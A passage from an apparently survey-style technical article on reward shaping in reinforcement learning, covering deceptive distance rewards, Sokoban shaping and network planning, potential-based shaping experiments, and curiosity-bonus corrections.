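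The same study found the problem in two tasks with no walls in the way. In one, the agent moves around a grid of 169 squares and switches them on or off to copy a pattern, with a penalty for each square that differs. It can finish without ever increasing the number of wrong squares. But an untrained agent switches squares more or less at random. If the pattern has 20 squares on, its first switch is wrong about 88% of the time, so it learns to stop switching. PPO with plain distance never made progress, whereas PPO with sibling rivalry learned the task. In the other task, the agent builds a structure out of blocks in the video game *Minecraft*. With a penalty for every misplaced or missing block, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

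None of these traps is a dead end, since the agent can leave the corridor, switch a square back or remove a block. The study is still the most relevant of the older experiments to ordinary practice, because a sensible designer might choose its reward without meaning to mislead anyone. But the researchers looked for tasks where distance rewards cause trouble, so the study provides little evidence of how often such trouble occurs. A straight corridor, where distance is a good guide, has no false optimum.

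In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) built two similar tasks with a barrier between the agent and the goal. The agent is a point in one task and a four-legged robot in the other, and at every step it loses reward in proportion to its distance from the goal. Moving straight ahead reduces the penalty at first but leaves the agent at the barrier. The distance penalty is the whole task reward, so it isn't strictly shaping, but it has the same effect. The agent can back away from the barrier, but the point has only 50 steps and the robot 400, so an agent that waits too long runs out of time to get round it.

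Pacchiano and colleagues use a form of evolution strategies, which makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, tries each one, and shifts the policy towards the copies that did well. They score each copy partly on its reward and partly on how differently it behaves from the last two policies. In five runs per task, theirs was the only method tested that got both agents to the goal. The others were an older method that also rewards novelty and a policy-gradient method that explores by adding noise to its network.

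The result depended on how the researchers summarised behaviour. For the point agent, comparing final positions worked, but comparing every position along the way did not. For the robot, they chose a summary based on rewards because they found the robot needed it to learn to walk. A designer with a new task would have to choose a summary without knowing where the barrier was.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

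*Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying rewards by a factor that grows during training, which gives recent experience more weight. A growth rate of 2% per 100,000 steps improved average scores on Atari games and simulated robots. The researchers suspected that higher rates might make an agent easier to mislead, so they tested Q-learning agents on an icy grid where the task itself gives a reward of 0.25 for reaching an easy goal and 1 for reaching a distant one. Reaching either goal ends the episode, so an agent that takes the easy one can't go on to the distant one.

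Thirty-two agents trained under each condition for two million steps. An agent counted as trapped if its final policy reached the easy goal more often than the distant one. The agents' rate of random exploration fell gradually, reaching its minimum either halfway through training or at the end.

| Growth in rewards per 100,000 steps | Trapped, exploration fades by halfway | Trapped, exploration fades by the end |
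|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 31.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 28.1% | 0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 96.9% |

The top row is the most useful for judging ordinary learners. With the same environment and rewards, six of 32 agents fell into the trap under the shorter exploration schedule, and none did under the longer one. Longer exploration prevented this on a small grid, where random moves can still reach the distant goal.

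A rough calculation suggests why the high growth rates do so much damage. At 50%, rewards grow fourfold in about 340,000 steps, so an easy goal reached now counts as much as a distant goal reached that many steps earlier. At 5%, the same growth would take 2.8 million steps, longer than the entire training run.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a grid with a trap that gives a reward of 4 and a true goal that gives 10. Ordinary Q-learning visited the trap more and more often, reaching about 58 visits by episode 500. An agent that discounted rewards it was uncertain about made 93.7% fewer visits. Repeated visits suggest a reward loop more than a dead end, but the experiment shows that a basic kind of learner, still widely used, is easy to mislead.

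Recent tests of language models are less directly relevant. The closest in form adapts the marshmallow experiment, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two later. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite choose at each simulated minute whether to eat or wait. Eating earned 1 point and removed the model from the game, while waiting to the end earned 2. The model ate at the first opportunity in 12.5% of 19,200 runs and at some point in 24.1%.

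Most of this seems to come from role-play. The prompts told the model to act as a character, such as a child or someone who craves sweets. When the researchers removed both the age and the craving, the model waited to the end in nearly every run. Requiring the model to question itself before each choice raised the odds of eating by 42%. The choice is irreversible and the early reward is misleading, but the model did not learn from either reward, so the experiment measures how a prompt affects behaviour rather than the effect of training on such a reward.

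*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a stall that looks more like the older results. Gemma 2 models chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown payoffs. The smallest model tried only 40% of the options and the larger ones 65%. They kept choosing the best option they had seen and hardly tried anything new after the first ten steps. The other options remained available, so the models failed to explore rather than getting trapped, but a model that explores this little would be vulnerable to an early bonus.

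Language models have also played games from the framework that Anderson and colleagues used. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on six games, none from the deceptive set, though some allowed irreversible mistakes. All nine models failed every attempt at *Boulderdash*, where digging in the wrong order can trap the player under boulders, while the best planner won 56% of its attempts. The game also requires quick reactions and long routes, so the losses cannot be attributed to dead ends alone. Stronger models have since appeared.

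*DetourBench* (2026) offers a way to separate those causes. It searched each of 25 tasks exhaustively to find the smallest number of actions that solves it. When a language model fails, the benchmark can then calculate how many more actions the model needed, or record that an irreversible mistake had made the task unsolvable. Success rates across five models ranged from 58.7% to 96.0%. The tasks contain no misleading reward, but the same measurement in a game like *SisterSaviour* would distinguish a program that was misled by the reward from one that ran out of time.

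## Sokoban: measurements on a trained network

The traps in those experiments were deliberate. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, dead ends are part of the game, and the usual shaped reward is meant to help agents learn to play. Researchers have also examined the internals of a network trained on this reward to find out how it plans. This gives better evidence of why an agent enters a dead end than its score alone.

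### The puzzle and its reward

The player moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, provided the square beyond is free. The player can never pull a box. A box in a corner therefore stays there for good, a position that *PACE* (2026) calls an "unrecoverable deadlock", and unless the corner is a target the level is lost. A box on its target can also block the only route for another. The episode continues after either mistake. (Researchers also use Sokoban to test agents built on language models, and the prompt in *GraphHCA* (2026) tells the model to check that each push does not trap the box.)

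The common reward scheme comes from Weber, Racanière and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained agents on randomly generated levels with four boxes, and added shaping rewards because random moves almost never solve such a level.

| Event | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | −0.1 | Encourage the agent to finish quickly |
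| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 | Encourage the agent to place boxes |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 | Prevent a reward loop |
| Finishing the level | +10 | Strongly reward a solution |

With open floor around a target, an agent can push a box off it, walk round the box and push it back on in six steps. Without the −1 for pushing the box off, each round would earn 1 for pushing it back on and lose 0.6 for the six steps, a net gain of 0.4.

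Without discounting, the two box rewards together equal the change in a potential, the number of boxes on targets. They differ from proper potential-based shaping, which other researchers have tried in Sokoban, because the remaining potential is never subtracted from the agent's reward when the episode ends.

A level stops after 120 steps if the agent has not solved it. Weber and colleagues treat this as an interruption, so the learning method may add an estimate of the final position's value.

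### Is solving always optimal?

Weber and colleagues state that under this scheme "it is always optimal to solve the level", and conclude that their shaping is valid. Without discounting, it is easy to prove that solving the level is optimal. If no box starts on a target, the box rewards add up to the number of boxes on targets at the end, which is at most three in an unsolved level. Over 120 steps, an agent that never solves the level gets at most 3 − 12 = −9, while one that solves it on the last step gets 4 + 10 − 12 = 2.

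The gap is usually much wider. An agent that solves the level in 30 steps has a return of

4 + 10 − 30 × 0.1 = 11

while an agent that places three boxes, locks the level and wanders until step 120 has a return of

3 − 120 × 0.1 = −9

The finishing reward accounts for 10 of the difference of 20, the fourth box for 1 and the 90 extra steps for 9. The step penalty counts against the dead end, as it does at the fork with a door that does not end the episode.

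Discounting weakens the result. Suppose a greedy route places boxes on steps 5, 10 and 15 and thereby locks the level, while a patient route places them on steps 15, 20, 25 and 30 and solves it. Their returns are

greedy: γ⁴ + γ⁹ + γ¹⁴ − 0.1(1 − γ¹²⁰)/(1 − γ)

patient: γ¹⁴ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁴ + 11γ²⁹ − 0.1(1 − γ³⁰)/(1 − γ)

The 11 combines the last box with the reward for finishing.

| Discount factor | Greedy route | Patient route |
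|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.00 | 11.00 |
| 0.97 | −0.95 | 4.25 |
| 0.95 | −0.06 | 2.07 |
| 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The greedy and patient routes have equal returns at a discount factor of about 0.912, and the greedy route has the higher return below that. The box bonuses cause this, not the step penalty. Removing the penalty only moves the point of equal returns to about 0.915, while removing the bonuses makes the patient route better at every discount factor.

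Even at a higher discount factor, the greedy route can have the higher return if the solution is long. Suppose γ is 0.97 and the patient agent takes N steps, again placing its boxes at five-step intervals at the end. The greedy route has the higher return once N reaches 68, or 70 if the learning method adds a correct value estimate at the time limit. The claim therefore needs a condition on the discount factor and the length of the solution, which typical levels meet comfortably at 0.97.

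The reward is antishaped for these two routes even when its optimum is right. Without discounting, the greedy agent has the higher running total from step 5 to step 24. The totals are equal from step 25 to step 29, and the patient agent goes ahead only when it solves the puzzle on step 30.

### Lookahead under the same reward

The DeepMind study offers some evidence that limited foresight, more than a wrong optimum, causes failures in practice. Its standard agent, a network without explicit lookahead, solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion steps of training. A larger version reached 70%. Weber and colleagues then gave an agent a learned model of the game, which it could use to simulate the results of its moves before choosing one. It solved 85% of levels with five simulated steps and more than 90% with fifteen.

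Their best agents needed about 50 steps to solve a level, so five steps of lookahead seldom reached the reward for finishing. Weber and colleagues suggest that short lookahead helps because it lets the agent learn about moves it cannot undo, such as pushing a box against the wrong wall. Predicted rewards were useful but not essential. An agent whose model predicted only future screens learned more slowly but solved nearly 80% of levels after three billion training steps.

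All these agents trained on the same shaped reward. If dead ends had maximized that reward in most levels, agents with better lookahead should not have solved so many more levels. But the comparison does not show how the agents would have done without the bonuses.

### Six extra steps to think

*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024; analysis expanded in a 2025 revision) is a more detailed study from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The team reproduced a network that DeepMind researchers had designed in 2019. It has 1.29 million parameters and no built-in model of the game. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries an internal memory from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a problem over several steps.

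The researchers trained it for two billion steps on 900,000 levels, using DeepMind's four rewards and a discount factor of 0.97. They cut episodes off at a random point between 91 and 120 steps. The trained network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels. It solved 76.6% of medium levels and 42.8% of hard levels, both of which DeepMind had selected because earlier networks failed them.

To give the network more computation before its first move, the researchers showed it the opening position several times. Six of these extra steps, which carried no penalty, raised the success rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. Further steps did not improve it.

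Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspected that, without thinking time, the network was starting on a greedy solution for some of the boxes and making the rest impossible. To check, they compared when it placed each box with and without thinking time. On levels that it solved only with six thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later when given those steps. Across all 50,000 medium levels, however, it placed every box sooner with thinking time. Thinking time therefore delays the first boxes in levels where an early push was a mistake, rather than slowing the network in general.

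In one level, for example, the network without thinking time first pushed a box one square to the right and then went back for another. By then, it could no longer get a third box to its target. It went on to place two of the remaining boxes and then mostly stayed still. With thinking time, it began with a different box and solved the level.

The timing result has a weakness, because the researchers selected levels where the network had failed without thinking time. Thinking time turned failure into success on 6.87% of levels and success into failure on 2.23%, so part of the 6.87% may reflect small disturbances that can change the outcome in either direction. Comparing box timings on the 2.23% would help show how much of the haste is specific to levels solved only with thinking time. The greedy pattern still fits both the timings and the example well.

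### Paying to pace in circles

The network sometimes gains extra computation time by walking in a circle back to where it started, without touching a box. Each step incurs a penalty of 0.1 and the puzzle stays unchanged, so this can at first look like a defect in the policy.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Forcing the network to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. They also made the network stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. Waiting usually gave the network the same benefit as the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same route it had taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical complete solution.

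The network also tends to pace when its plan is poor. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to predict which way each box would later move. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that penalises both missed and false moves. On hard levels the score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 elsewhere.

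For a more direct test, the researchers trained new networks that could choose to stand still (a no-op). The penalty for a move was still 0.1, but the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1, depending on the network. The networks used more no-ops when the no-op penalty was lower, while the total number of steps they spent waiting or pacing stayed roughly constant. If pacing were mostly accidental, no-ops should not have replaced it. The networks solved between about 60% and 70% of medium levels after 800 million training steps.

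Some pacing has no such purpose. When the network has locked a level, it often walks in circles until time runs out. It can't end the episode early, so this loses no more reward than any other way of using the remaining steps. In one training level, it also kept putting a box on a target, taking it off and putting another box on the same target. The +1 for placing a box and the −1 for removing it cancel apart from a small effect of discounting, so a planning error explains this behaviour better than a profitable loop does.

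### How the network plans

The network can enter dead ends by acting before its plan is ready only if it makes plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence of planning in a network of the same design, which they trained for 250 million steps. For each square, they used probes to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Across the whole board, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

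The network usually formed the routes over several steps. It extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and worked on several at once. In some levels it began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate.

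To test whether the network uses the plans that can be read from it, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then changed the network's internal activity to favour the long route. Changes to the final layer made the network solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

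*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) traced much of the planning mechanism in FAR.AI's original network. The network keeps several grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. A high number in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box right from that square. Other parts of the network extend each path one square at a time, and a path from a box forms a route when it meets a path from a target.

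A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last few squares so that another route can replace it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. To test how much these path channels matter, the researchers repeatedly wiped the channels' memory of earlier steps. The success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the memory of the remaining channels.

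The path channels do not appear to track the step penalty. If they did, longer paths should have weaker activity, since each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no such weakening. The network usually picks the shorter route because a short path takes fewer operations to complete. In a custom level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, they started the network with all but the last two squares of each path already drawn, and it chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left to draw and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

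### Rational greed or an unfinished plan?

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the network's greedy behavior may be rational, given that it needs time to plan. Each step spent thinking reduces the reward, so acting quickly might earn more on average even if it sometimes makes a level unsolvable. Alternatively, acting quickly may not increase the average reward, and the network may just be acting before it has finished planning.

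Without discounting, pausing to think looks worthwhile on medium levels. Six steps of pacing reduce the total reward by 0.6, and solving a level gives about 20 more than locking it, so the pause increases the expected reward if it raises the success rate by more than 3 percentage points. The measured gain was 4.7 points. The network already solves 99.3% of ordinary levels, which resemble those in training. Solving the remaining 0.7% would add only 0.14 to the average reward per level, less than the 0.6 lost by pausing for six steps every time.

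At the discount factor used in training (γ = 0.97), pausing lowers the expected return on medium levels too. The earlier returns were 4.25 for a solved level and −0.95 for a locked one, so with 76.6% of levels solved, the average is about 3.0. Six steps of pacing add 0.56 in discounted penalties and reduce the value of everything afterwards by 17%, for a total loss of about 1.06. Solving another 4.7% of levels gains only about 0.20. These figures come from invented routes and ignore the solutions that thinking shortens, but the loss is about five times the gain. They support the idea that some haste is rational, though much of the pressure to hurry comes from discounting rather than the step penalty.

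However, the network can limit its pacing to levels where its plan is poor, and the measurements suggest that it has partly learned to do so. Its success rate on medium levels also rose from 47.9% to 76.6% between 100 million and two billion training steps. This would be surprising if locking those levels had been the best policy available to it, though the later network was also a better planner and may have needed less time.

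In the no-op experiment, networks that could wait at half the usual step penalty did not wait more in total, which suggests that the penalty is not the main limit on thinking. But halving the penalty removes only about a fifth of the reward lost by waiting. For a level worth 4.25, each step of delay loses 0.1 to the full penalty and another 0.13 to discounting.

The internal evidence suggests that the immediate cause of the greedy failures is an unfinished plan. The plan is inaccurate at the start of a level and improves with time, and the network settles on whichever path connects first without subtracting the penalty for each step. Training could still have favoured settling quickly because it earned more reward on average, so acting on an unfinished plan in a particular level is compatible with a policy that is rational across many levels. The account is also incomplete, because the greedy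 failures often involve pushing boxes in the wrong order, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

None of these studies trained a network without the box bonuses or without the step penalty. The results therefore show that a capable agent trained on this shaped reward sometimes rushes into dead ends, but not that the shaping causes it to. A network trained only on the finishing reward might rush in the same way, or might never learn to solve the puzzle. To measure the effect of each term, researchers would need to train otherwise identical networks with each term removed in turn, then compare how often the networks make a level unsolvable and how early they place the first box.

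## Experiments with potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but the proof does not cover how fast an agent learns or how often it fails while learning. Ng and colleagues ran the first tests in 1999, in grid worlds where the agent could always recover from a wrong move, and shaping made it learn faster. Most later test environments have no dead ends either, so experiments in them mainly measure learning speed and reward loops.

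### Starting values and step rewards

Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential for a Q-learning agent on a 25 by 25 grid where only the goal gives a reward. Every correct move then earns a shaped reward of 0, and every wrong move earns less. The agent learned quickly when all its Q values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

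The first update causes this. If every Q value starts at Q₀, the first try of an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. With Q₀ = 1, even a correct move's reward is below that threshold, so the agent lowers the move's estimate and tries other actions. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is negative, and the rewards for some wrong moves exceed it too.

Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by shifting the potential of every non-terminal state by a constant:

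Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

Here r is the task reward for an ordinary step. The shift adds b to the reward for every move that doesn't end the episode. For example, if r is −1 and Q₀ is 0, then b is 1 and the shift cancels the step penalty.

The experiment used a grid, with three starting values and five runs per setting. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent needed the matching shift to find the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When each step gave a reward of −1, the runs with the matching shift either succeeded quickly or failed altogether. The failed runs were the ones mentioned earlier that got stuck at a time-limit cut-off. They got stuck because, with γ = 0.95, that shift lowers every potential by 20 and makes any ending attractive to the agent.

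The same effect may explain the results on Cart Pole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Each step earns 1, and the episode ends if the pole falls. This task has dead ends, because a pole that leans too far will fall whatever the agent does. A DQN agent whose potential favoured an upright pole learned faster than an unshaped one when b was zero or negative, but barely learned to balance the pole when b was positive. With γ = 0.99 and b = 1, the shift lowers every potential by 100, so dropping the pole earns tens of points at once, while keeping it up earns about 2 per step. A negative b makes the fall an immediate loss. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, but an untrained agent gets opposite feedback about failure.

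The third task, Mountain Car, has no dead ends. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out, and each step gives a reward of −1. With the car's speed as the potential, agents solved the task reliably only when b was 0 or 1, and they did best when b was 1.

Even a well-matched potential can fail to produce a measurable gain. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) trained PPO on a trading game with a known solution, using the exact optimal value as the potential. The average shaped reward for an action was then a penalty proportional to its squared distance from the best action, so in principle the agent only had to look one step ahead. Across five pairs of runs with matched starting conditions, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. It also increased the spread of per-step rewards by about 75%, which may have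 offset some of the benefit.

Shaping can also help or hurt depending on the choice of potential. In a grid world with safety rules, *RECREG* (2026) compared two potential-based schemes. One made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy, while the other made it more stable and led to an optimal one.

### A running robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run at a commanded speed and turn on command. The task reward also included penalties for effort and jerky movement, and a penalty of 100 for ending the episode by tipping over, moving too fast or colliding with itself. The shaping rewarded an upright body, a set height and well-aligned joints. One group of agents received these rewards directly at every step, another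 received them as changes in a potential, and a third received only the task reward.

With ten runs per group, agents trained with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and reached a slightly higher final task reward. Their final task reward also varied less across runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping.

The main benefit of potential-based shaping was that performance changed little when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct shaping, large weights led the agent to sacrifice the task for the shaping reward, especially when that reward was for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the directly shaped robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the rewarded 0.60, while the robot with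 potential-based shaping ran at 0.639.

Jeon and colleagues modified the theorem's form of potential-based shaping because they found that discounting the potential made learning unstable. They used Φ(s') − Φ(s) while still training with a discount factor of 0.99. This adds 0.01Φ(s') per step to the standard form, a small ongoing reward for good posture. The task includes irreversible failure, since a robot that has begun to topple may be unable to recover. But they did not compare how often the groups fell during training, and none of the potentials identified states from which a fall was unavoidable.

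### Sokoban with a solver

Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, built knowledge of dead ends into the shaping. They ran A* search from each position to find d(s), the number of steps left to a solution, and used −d(s) as the potential. The search also identifies positions with no solution.

They trained A2C agents on 100 levels with one box, 100 with two and 60 with three, and compared this shaping with the usual Sokoban reward alone, which already includes box bonuses and a step penalty. Both agents solved the one-box levels, but the one with the solver's help learned about four times faster. On the two-box and three-box levels, whose shortest solutions averaged about 12 steps, it solved the puzzles within 50,000 training steps, while the other agent solved only about 20%. These figures are averages over five runs. The study trained and tested the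 agents on the same levels, so it does not show whether they could solve new puzzles.

The shaping stops being potential-based when the agent locks a level, which means making the puzzle unsolvable. The move that locks it earns −d(s) − 1, where d(s) is the number of steps left, and later moves earn no shaping reward. In a level that takes 12 steps, an agent that solves it gets 12 in total shaping reward. An agent that locks it on the first move gets −13, and one that locks it with two steps left gets 10 − 3 = 7. In general, locking a level with d steps left earns 2d + 1 less than solving it.

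The shaping therefore includes a direct penalty for entering a dead end, as well as guidance from the distances. Yang and colleagues did not test the two parts separately or count how many levels each agent locked. The experiment is a good demonstration of how much a signal that recognises dead ends might help, but the shaping requires a program that can already solve the puzzle. They note that the search becomes too slow on harder levels.

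### Crossing lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar made the most direct comparison of plain and potential-based bonuses in a task with irreversible failure. In LavaCrossing, a PPO agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. They used one potential based on the distance along the shortest safe route and another based on the straight-line distance. A plain bonus paid the agent for increases in the potential but deducted nothing for decreases:

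F = max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s))

The route-distance potential worked better than the task reward alone, but the straight-line potential did not, and it more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with the plain bonus.

The straight-line result is probably another case of the blind-alley problem, because the shortest line to the goal can cross lava. If the potential is also negative, as in the paper's main derivation, stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward.

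The plain bonus more likely failed because of a reward loop. An agent that steps forward, turns round, steps back and turns round again uses six moves and earns the same bonus each time. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 17, times the bonus for one step of progress, and the agent never has to go near the lava. The experiment is strong evidence against this plain bonus, but a bonus that the agent can collect only once would need its own test.

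### Advice from an unreliable expert

A designer may have advice that is not naturally a potential, such as "moving right is usually good". Dynamic potential-based advice learns a potential during training so that its changes reproduce the advice. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found an error in the proof of the method's guarantee. The potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the shaping lowers the value of each action by a different amount. This amount is the potential's current value, which keeps changing, but the original proof used the starting value, which is zero.

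A demonstration of the flaw used a grid of four squares and an "expert" that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method failed to learn the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back to the Q values fixed this, but agents using the corrected method with good advice learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), separately learns the value of the task and the value of following the advice, and combines them only when the agent chooses an action. PIES recovered from the bad advice on the small grid. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20 by 20 grid and on Cart Pole.

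Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly the advice faded based on its quality. On the small grid, the bad expert's advice faded over 5 episodes and the good expert's over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance. Neither grid had a dead end. In a task with one, advice that led the agent into it would have the most influence at the start of training, when the agent has no experience to counter it.

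### Taking a bonus back later

Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, are hard to write as an ordinary potential because they depend on what the agent has seen before. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such bonuses by paying them as usual and subtracting them all on the last move. If an episode has N moves and the bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, the last move earns

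−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting over the delay, so each bonus and its repayment cancel when discounted back to the start of the episode. A more general version, Generalized Reward Matching, can subtract each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it. Both versions can subtract the average bonus at every step, so that the last move does not always look bad.

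The delay is deliberate because Forbes and colleagues want the agent to follow the bonus for a while before learning that it is worth nothing in the long run. This helps exploration, but if the bonus rewarded the agent for entering a dead end, the delay would also keep attracting the agent there for longer.

The first experiments used DoorKey, where a PPO agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. No action can make the task impossible, but each episode ends after at most 640 steps. The plain bonus was largest on the first visit to a location in an episode and shrank with each return. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training for the versions that subtract the average bonus.

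| Method | Weight 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Weight 0.02, γ = 0.995 | Weight 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Subtracted at the end | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Subtracted after 10 steps | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Subtracted after 1 step | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

At the higher discount factor, the agent needed some bonus to learn the task, but the plain bonus made it delay finishing. Subtracting each bonus one or ten steps after it was given removed most of the delay.

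The second test did include irreversible failure. In cliff walking, the agent has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. Falling gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode, reaching the goal gives 100, and every other move gives −1. A Q-learning agent with no bonus found the best route, 13 moves long, in about 500 episodes. An agent with a plain curiosity bonus took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. Most of the converted bonuses that subtracted the average did about as well as no bonus.

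This comparison provides little evidence about whether conversion prevents falls, because the researchers reported rewards and episode lengths but not the number of falls, and the task already penalized falls heavily. A positive bonus at every step also works like an alive bonus, which would explain why the plain bonus led to longer routes. On a wider grid with a more distant goal, the methods' final routes differed in length by only about one step on average.

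### *Montezuma's Revenge* and ADOPS

The conversion methods failed on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a much longer task with sparse rewards and many ways to die. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared them with a baseline of PPO plus a plain curiosity bonus.

The agent never scored when all bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the amount subtracted for an early bonus can be about 10¹⁹ times the bonus itself. These penalties made the agent stand still almost from the start of training. Subtracting each bonus after one step worked better, but the agent still scored significantly lower than it did with the plain bonus. A version of PIES did well early on, then declined as its bonus faded to zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

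Forbes and colleagues therefore proposed ADOPS, in which the agent estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward but better with bonuses included, ADOPS lowers its bonus until the action is slightly worse overall. If an action is at least as good on task reward but worse with bonuses included, ADOPS raises its bonus.

At the fork with a goal reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 3.14 and the door is worth 0. If the agent knows these values and the only bonus in the task is 4.5 for taking the door, ADOPS would cut that bonus to just under 3.14. It would leave a bonus of 1 unchanged, because the door would still be the worse choice. But an agent that has never reached the goal estimates the task value of both moves as 0, so ADOPS leaves the bonus of 4.5 in place. ADOPS therefore does not protect the agent from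 a dead end until the agent has learned how much reward it loses by entering.

Most methods had 20 runs on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Every version of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain bonus, and the improvement over PIES was statistically significant for each. The best version, which phases in the corrections as the agent's estimates improve, also beat the plain bonus significantly (p = 0.038). The researchers did not report how often agents died, which would have been useful because, as they mention, curiosity can draw agents in this game towards danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

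The paper also proves that shaping can preserve the best policies without being potential-based. Its example is a shaping reward equal to the task reward, which only doubles every reward. The total added still depends on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping does not allow. The converse proved by Ng and colleagues does not apply to ADOPS, which adjusts the bonus using estimates for the task at hand. The guarantee for ADOPS assumes that those estimates are accurate and that the learner does not settle on a policy it could improve by changing one action.

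### Rewarding what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced during training, not only on its current state. The potential can then rise when the agent gains useful information. They prove that if the potential is bounded and never falls, its effect on the choice of policy eventually becomes negligible.

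The experiments used PPO in Mountain Car, with ten runs per method. A plain bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley encouraged the agent to climb, but the agent then learned to avoid the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential avoided this problem but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the agent lost reward whenever the car rolled back to gain speed. The third method used a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far in training as the potential, which does not fall when the car rolls back. With this method, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

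In a smaller test, an agent could walk along a row of states to a reward or stay near the start and watch a "television" that changed randomly. With a strong curiosity bonus, the agent learned to watch the television. When Lidayan and colleagues split the bonus into an ordinary potential and a measure of how much the agent had learned about its environment, the agent reliably reached the reward. Both tests involve reward loops, since the car can turn back towards the goal and the agent can walk away from the television.

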